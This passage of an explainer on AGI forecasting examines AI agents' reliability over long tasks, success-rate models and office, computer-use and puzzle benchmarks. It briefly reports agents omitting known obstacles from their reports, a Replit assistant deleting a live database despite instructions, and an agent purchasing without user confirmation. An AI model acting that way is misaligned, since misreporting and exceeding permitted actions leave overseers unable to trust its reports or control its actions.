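A 180% increase means *k* is 2.8. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release, the formula gives 1.3, which matches the increase in releases. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. To go further, AI would have to take over those jobs too. (More coding activity isn't quite the same thing as faster coding, so the match shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

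Downloads are weaker evidence of ability, because demand for new software is limited and a good program may find no users if similar ones already exist.

### Missing ability or slow adoption

When AI produces less in practice than its test scores suggest, the AI may be unable to do the work, or people may not yet have arranged to let it. If AGI is defined by ability, only the first explanation bears directly on when it will arrive. For example, an agent that would get a third of an insurer's claims wrong lacks the ability to do the work, but an agent that would decide them well has it, even if the insurer won't use the agent until its lawyers approve.

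Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change. They point out that factories gained little from electricity for decades because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around it. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, even if the methods improve quickly. They also doubt that benchmarks measure what makes professional work hard, since a lawyer's job, for example, involves much more than answering exam questions.

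People who expect AGI soon have a good reply to the argument about institutions. Their forecasts depend on a few AI companies using AI for their own research, not on hospitals, courts or insurers changing in 2027, and those companies are adopting AI extremely quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 worth by October. Between May and October, agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every calendar day.

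If OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, though, reluctance to adopt AI can't be the main reason, because its researchers are experts in these systems, have early access to the best models and can spend almost without limit. Some of the failures may come from missing context, such as a decision that the team made at lunch and never wrote down. Better records would prevent some of these failures without any change to the model, but a new employee would often have noticed that something was missing and asked. Missing context is therefore partly a problem with how companies use AI and partly a limit of the model.

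Narayanan and Kapoor's group has since tested ability more directly. Their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment by Peter Kirgis and colleagues in which the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down the papers' main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the results in training or found them online. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

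The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the text and carried on. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions encouraging them to spend it.

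The agents faced no institutional obstacles, so these are failures of ability. The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also seems that a company could train away some of the faults within months, such as ignoring a page limit or leaving money unspent. It is less obvious how to train an agent to recognise that its best idea deserves a better test.

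## How reliable AI agents are over long tasks

METR's headline time horizons are based on a 50% success rate, which is a poor standard for a job, especially when one piece of work depends on another. Suppose an employee does one task a day and the week's work is usable only if all five tasks are done right. With a 50% chance of success on each task, the work is usable in 3% of weeks. That share rises to 33% with an 80% chance on each task, and to 95% with a 99% chance.

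METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate, and doesn't present it as good enough for work. People often fail METR's longer tasks too, but they are new to the problem, and an employee who is stuck can usually say so before handing in something wrong.

### Errors that add up over many steps

The simplest argument that long tasks will defeat AI treats a task as a chain. If every one of *n* steps has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *q* regardless of the others, the chance of completing the task is *q* to the power *n*:

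| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. In the table, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises that to 90%.

The argument that small errors add up over a long task assumes that agents never fix their mistakes, which is often false. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled without clear feedback on whether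 they were on track. A programming agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but an agent writing a market forecast gets no such signal.

Steps aren't independent either, so the formula can be too pessimistic. If an agent misunderstands one assignment in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, its error rate per step is 1%, yet it completes 99% of its assignments. The formula can also be too optimistic, because an unnoticed early error can make all the later steps harder.

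### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here *S* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. *T*₅₀ acts as a half-life, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by *T*₅₀. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

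The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from the half-life:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The last column below shows how much later each stricter horizon would reach a given length than the 50% horizon would, if all of them double every 3.6 months.

| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 10 months |
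| 99% | about 1/70 | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 34 months |

Using the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025, Ord estimated that agents would take about four years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time. Even at the faster pace, if agents could do a month-long task half the time in 2027, they wouldn't do it 99% of the time until 2029.

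### How the model compares with METR's data

The model looked reasonable when Ord proposed it. It did worse on several later models:

| Model | METR's suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 3 h 51 min |
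| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1, corrected | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 5 h 9 min |

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older OpenAI model, had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. By the 80% measure, there was no progress between those two releases. The Mythos Preview figure, from the METR chart that Naam reproduces, suggests that the 80% horizon then grew quickly.

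Part of the shortfall comes from Opus 4.6's occasional failures at very easy tasks, which flatten METR's curve and shorten the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell. That raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about a tenth to about a quarter, much closer to Ord's third. Errors in the recorded human times also make 80% horizons look too short, by perhaps 20%, though METR is very unsure of that number.

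This adjustment makes sense for estimating how hard a task the model can manage. But it makes the model look more reliable than it is, because it removes the occasional failures at easy tasks, which matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. By February 2026, when he published *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he had seen fits of a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task:

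$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The number *s* sets the scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. With *k* at 0.6, an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% if the failure rate were constant. Its 80% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is roughly 1/1,200 of it.

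It is tempting to conclude that an agent gets safer the further it gets into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then. But the same pattern appears if some tasks are simply easier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest, with a constant failure rate on each:

| Task length | Average success | Prediction from the first row if all tasks were alike |
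|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 36% | 8% |

The average falls more and more slowly, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a constant or even a rising failure rate could produce a curve like METR's, so even a precise measurement of the curve can't show whether the rate is falling, constant or rising.

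Repeated runs of the same task show how much of the variation lies between tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task, for five leading models on the original suite. This finding depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and on the newer suite the result changes with how METR obtained the human completion times. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

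Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. If Opus 4.6 failed at a constant rate, as Ord's model assumes, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 20 seconds. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

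METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons because those two have grown at similar rates, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in the original study. That is a reasonable guess for benchmarks, but Naam found that the 80% horizon grew slowly on real work at OpenAI, which is a reason to doubt that the guess holds in practice.

### Other kinds of reliability

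Two agents with the same average success rate can differ a lot in usefulness. Suppose one always completes the same eight tasks out of ten, and the other has an 80% chance of completing each of the ten. After a short trial, an employer can give the first agent only the eight tasks it can do, but the second could still fail at any task it is given.

An agent's success can also depend on the wording of the request. Agents may be poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match their results. Some failures, such as deleting a company's records, are much worse than others, such as leaving a report unfinished.

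In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured these properties separately. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents had to answer research questions using the web and files on the GAIA benchmark, and handle an airline's customer service on τ-bench. They attempted each task five times, and also faced five rewordings of it, deliberate tool failures, and changes to data formats. Each agent then rated its own confidence.

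For each task, the measure of consistency in outcomes is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that passes all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both are predictable. An agent that passes four out of five scores only 0.36.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though accuracy rose a lot. The individual measures varied:

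- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- **Robustness** was good when tools broke or data arrived in a new format. Oddly, many models had more trouble with a harmless rewording of the instructions, though the latest ones were generally somewhat better.
- **Calibration** improved noticeably. But on GAIA, models did not get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. An agent can be calibrated on average by saying "80% sure" every time, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.
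- **Severity** improved too. The newest models broke the airline's rules less often, and most violations were minor. The commonest was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The finding of slow progress depends partly on how the team combined its measures. The overall score includes resistance to tool failures, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. An agent also scores lower if it reaches the right answer by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers. The airline test has only 26 tasks because the team dropped 24 of the original 50 for errors such as wrong answer keys. None of this explains the low consistency in outcomes, but GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are newer than any model in the study.

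Models look more consistent in METR's runs. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which requiring four successes out of four makes the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under the half-life model, it would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. On METR's tasks, then, much of what looks like random failure comes from particular tasks that a model can't do.

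According to a newer figure from OpenAI, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports. This would correspond to 91% success on a single attempt if every question were equally hard for the model, but only 62.5% if it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong. At either rate, an analyst would still need to check its answers before passing them on.

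### When checking makes an unreliable worker useful

An agent that often fails can still save money if someone can find its failures cheaply. Let *a* be the cost of an attempt, *c* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance of success, *d* the share of failures that the check catches, *h* the cost of having a person do the work, and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. If a person redoes the work after every failure the check catches, the expected cost per task is

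$$a + c + (1-p)\big[d\,h + (1-d)\,L\big]$$

Say the agent succeeds 80% of the time at $10 an attempt, a check costs $40 and catches 90% of failures, and a person would charge $300:

| Who does the work | An undetected error costs $1,000 | An undetected error costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $300 | $300 |
| Agent, unchecked | $210 | $4,010 |
| Agent, checked | $124 | $504 |

The agent costs less than the person when errors are cheap, even if nobody checks its work, but more when errors are expensive, even with checking, although it is equally accurate in both cases. The table assumes that the person never makes errors, which biases the comparison against the agent. If the person also made a $20,000 error in one task out of a hundred, the average cost of using the person would rise to $500 per task.

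Rabanser and colleagues also point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before using it. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be a good assistant but unacceptable if it acts without supervision.

Checking is most valuable when it costs almost nothing and catches almost every error, as with a formal proof. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts at $10 each then costs $200 per success, which is still less than paying the person. But retrying helps only if attempts at the same task have different results, and in METR's data they usually don't.

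Human research involves a lot of failure too. Leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. AI research may therefore need much less than 99% reliability, provided that someone can recognise the failures. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that AI models gave more improvement for the money than people in that contest only up to a certain budget, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 across the six models tested.

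An agent's work is harder to check if its report is incomplete. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the example above, if such omissions cut the share of failures caught from 90% to 60%, the checked agent would cost $1,686 per task when errors are expensive. A supervisor who can't trust the report has to inspect the work, which can take nearly as long as doing it for tasks that require judgement.

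### The comparison with self-driving cars

Sceptics often point to self-driving cars as an example of how long reliability can take. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that did 98% of the steering itself, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Ten years later, a car built at Stanford won a 132-mile desert race with nobody on board. Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

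The last 2% took so long because the safety standard for driving is so high. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 90 million miles, so a system can drive well for thousands of miles and still be far too dangerous. Dangerous situations are also rare and varied, which makes it hard to collect enough examples for training. AI agents face a similar problem in jobs where most cases are routine and the harm comes from the unusual ones.

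There are good reasons to expect agents to improve faster than self-driving cars did. A programming agent can work on a copy of the code, run the tests and start again, while a car has to react within a second and can't undo a collision. The agent's developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel without endangering anyone. An AI company can also use an agent for its own research as soon as it is worth the money, without having to convince a regulator or the public that it is safe. On Ord's model, an agent's failure rate on tasks of a given length would fall tenfold in about a year if the 99% horizon really doubles every 3.6 months.

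These advantages apply mainly to work that an agent can repeat and someone can check. Rabanser and colleagues list several failures outside such work. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent that runs a company's servers or pays its bills is more like a self-driving car. AI could take over much of AI research without being dependable enough to run servers or pay bills. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI milestone would require both, because it covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

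## How far ability extends beyond technical work

To take over virtually all cognitive work, an AI would have to be dependable and also versatile, meaning competent at many kinds of work, including unfamiliar ones, without special preparation for each. Researchers can test at least four parts of versatility: how many occupations an AI can work in, how well it handles problems unlike any it has seen, whether it learns during a job, and whether it can work with images, screens and physical objects. An AI can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might draft good contracts, tax returns and lesson plans, yet repeat on the fiftieth contract a mistake that the client corrected on the first.

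### Paid work in other occupations

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work in 44 occupations, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience devised 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

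At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47% of tasks, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since run newer models on the public tasks, but its AI judge compares models only with one another, so the results can't show how close they have come to human performance.

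*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, the RLI, built from jobs that clients had already paid for. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D product models and musical arrangements. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, compared with about seven hours for a GDPval task. Human evaluators judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of AI versions that pass.

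| Best agent or model | When reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The newest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as those two models, which were only a couple of months old. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, notes that the top score has doubled roughly every three months but warns against extending the trend. One more doubling would take the score to 83%, and a second would exceed 100%.

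Better testing conditions explain part of the rise, but the models have also clearly improved a lot. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 24-hour limit, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. However, Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software. In the newer set-up, Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50.

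In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI, so the result depends heavily on the kind of work tested. Most GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet. The RLI favours multimedia projects because its evaluators must be able to judge the result by looking or listening, and models were much weaker at such projects. Brand and Burnham also point out that both benchmarks supply all the necessary information at the start and allow no discussion with the client. They expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more of their tasks, not that AI can replace them.

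Human evaluators are expensive, but automatic ones can be badly wrong. In one RLI project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch this. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that it had tuned on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

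Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, which also required the models to find context and use the organisation's tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average in October 2026. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, saw many charts in Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered one.

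In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch is one research organisation, so its results may not hold in other workplaces.

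Agents' Last Exam covers more industries. Its agents work in real professional software, and graders compare the files they produce with hidden reference answers, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leading with 45.9% on the 122 public tasks of the benchmark's latest version, which span 55 sub-industries. GPT-6 Astra is four tasks behind, at 42.6%. On both this benchmark and the RLI, the best models now complete somewhat under half of the projects, though with tidy instructions.

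### Task length in other fields

In July 2025 METR examined whether the growth it had seen in software also occurred in other fields. It estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, often using only a model's overall score. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the benchmarks mostly left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

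That comparison is now out of date, and newer data cast doubt on whether every field has a meaningful time horizon. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long the freelancers had taken, models did no worse on the longer ones, and if anything slightly better. Models still can't transcribe music well enough, although a skilled professional can do it quickly. Yet they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR had similarly noticed that models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones.

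The Center for AI Safety compares this unevenness to a jagged frontier. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### Screens and robots

A lot of office work consists of clicking through programs that have no convenient text interface. The OSWorld benchmark tests AI agents on this kind of work, and its second version is much harder than the first. The second version has 108 workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents need more than 250 steps on average, up from fewer than 30, and that most workflows involve at least two applications or services. If the agent needs information or permission, another AI model plays the user (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026).

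OSWorld 2.0 has a strict score, which counts only finished workflows, and a partial score, which gives credit for each completed step. Suppose an agent has to move a meeting, book a new room and tell the 12 people invited. If it forgets the last step, it might still earn two-thirds of the partial credit, but the 12 people will go to the wrong room.

| System | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
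| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 13% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The GPT-5.5 row comes from Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, and the others come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a site that tracks scores. Steel.dev also lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% partial credit. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the developers of the last two systems in the table reported their own results, and Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1.

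METR's method for benchmarks that report only an overall score gives a rough estimate of progress in computer use. If every workflow took a person the median 1.6 hours, and success rates fell with task length as steeply as they do on METR's own tasks, the 50% time horizon would be about 65 minutes for Fable 5.1 and 33 minutes for Simular Sai. In March 2025 the best horizon for visual computer use was around two minutes, so on these estimates it has doubled every three and a half to four and a half months.

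Computer use has improved very quickly, about as fast as software, but it has not caught up. GPT-6 Astra's software horizon of roughly 40 hours is 37 times as long as the higher computer-use estimate and 73 times as long as the lower one. METR found a gap of 40 to 100 times in 2025. The calculation here is crude because it spans two different versions of a benchmark, and the RLI results show that task length may be a poor guide to difficulty.

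There is much less evidence about physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Hinchcliffe gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 29.8%. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically for robots and that it can control real robots even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and a simulation leaves out many difficulties of a real kitchen or building site. The results matter a great deal for Hassabis's definition of AGI, which includes physical intelligence, but hardly at all for the LEAP survey's, which covers only non-physical work.

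### Unfamiliar games and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A model can do well at familiar kinds of work because its developers trained it on similar examples. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, therefore defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark it released in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid, tries some actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal.

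About 500 members of the public played the games in advance. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished it. A model scores high by finishing levels in few actions compared with that baseline, so trying everything at random helps it little.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

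The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets them carry forward any notes they write. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses a long record instead of dropping the oldest messages, as OpenAI's own products do.

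| Reasoning effort | Astra, Standard harness | Astra, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than at the highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the surrounding software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is fair, but the software didn't supply the ability on its own. When OpenAI made the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%. TNW also notes that much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison exaggerates how much the model itself improved.

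The 62.7% score measures how well Astra learns when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and this score is better for comparing companies. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra learns a new game with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. This second score seems more relevant to forecasting what AI will be able to do, because employers will use those features and the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

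It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, even carefully built earlier versions became vulnerable as companies expanded their training data to target them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's jump, which Anthropic has not explained. A model trained extensively on similar games would still have to work out the rules of each new one, but those rules would be of a familiar kind. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

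### What critics think is missing

Several well-known researchers and commentators think current AI lacks something basic. They most often mention continual learning, the ability to retain what one learns from experience and build on it. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed after training. During a session, the model can use anything in its context window, the text it can process at once. The next session starts with the same weights and no record of the earlier session unless someone has saved the text.

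The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that people are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures. He compared instructing a current AI model to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil try once, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to a new pupil who has never touched the instrument. He argued that no notes would be good enough for that to work. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

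Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee. He said current agents lacked continual learning and were weak at using computers and handling anything besides text. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. Both men spoke before any of the 2026 models existed.

Hassabis also lists continual learning, memory over long tasks and consistent reasoning among the missing abilities, but he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. People who agree about which abilities are missing can disagree by many years about the date because they differ over how hard those abilities will be to add.

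Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system can't get an adequate understanding of the physical world by predicting text. Animals, and children too young to read, learn how objects behave by watching and acting. LeCun wants to build systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan. He left Meta to start a company that works on this.

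Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the technology behind language models, do well on cases close to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and sees the code interpreters that companies now attach to their models as a step in that direction.

Many researchers shared some of these doubts. In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence that AI companies' confidence was not typical of the field. But the question was about a method, not a date, so someone who doubted that bigger models and more text would be enough could still have expected AGI by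 2027 from some other improvement. Companies have since added far more reinforcement learning, tools and memory to their models.

### Substitutes for learning on the job

Optimists can point to tests that once seemed to require general intelligence. François Chollet designed the first ARC benchmark in 2019 so that memorised knowledge would help little, and language models did badly on it for years. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026 and 90.4% on its successor, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). According to the paper on ARC-AGI-3, that benchmark was the only unsaturated one of its kind in March 2026. It stayed unsaturated for six months, if one accepts the Provider Adapter result. Karpathy's complaint about computer use is also much weaker now.

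Continual learning is harder to dismiss in this way, because most public benchmarks start every task afresh. The usual reply is that companies can find substitutes for it, such as a longer context window. A window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds about 750,000 English words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. An agent can therefore draw on as much text at once as a new employee might read in their first week.

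A job soon fills even a window of that size, and the agent then has to summarise its earlier work. Each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier repair failed. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental alternative in Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra keeps running notes from one window to the next instead of repeatedly summarising the same material, and it can search older windows for anything the notes leave out.

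AI companies can also retrain their models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about two months after Fable 5.1, and each new model can learn from examples of its predecessors' mistakes. This makes the model better at work in general, but doesn't teach it how a particular accounts department handles late invoices. An employer could train a private copy on its own records, but new training can make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

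The two ARC-AGI-3 scores offer some evidence about how good the substitutes are. Astra scored 62.7% with notes of its own choosing and a limited record of the game. This is roughly what Patel's example of the saxophone pupils would lead us to expect, since much of what a learner knows never gets into the notes. But a fuller memory raised the score to nearly 100% without any change to Astra's weights, so software can make up for a great deal within one puzzle game. A job lasts for years, and an employee has to learn things like which of two managers really makes the decisions and which customer complaints to take seriously. The scores are little evidence that the same software would work there.

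If someone solves continual learning, copies of one AI model could do different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, which Patel pointed out is something no employee can do. He therefore expects slower progress than many forecasters do until this problem is solved, and possibly very fast progress afterwards.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

An employer could test fairly directly whether an AI agent learns on the job. Suppose it gives the agent 200 real tasks in the order they arise and lets it keep notes. A second copy gets the same tasks but has no notes from earlier ones. The tasks would have to depend on one another, as they do in a real job, or there would be little to learn. If the first agent does no better than the second on the last 50 tasks, its notes are no substitute for learning. If it does better, the employer can compare its improvement with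 a new employee's.

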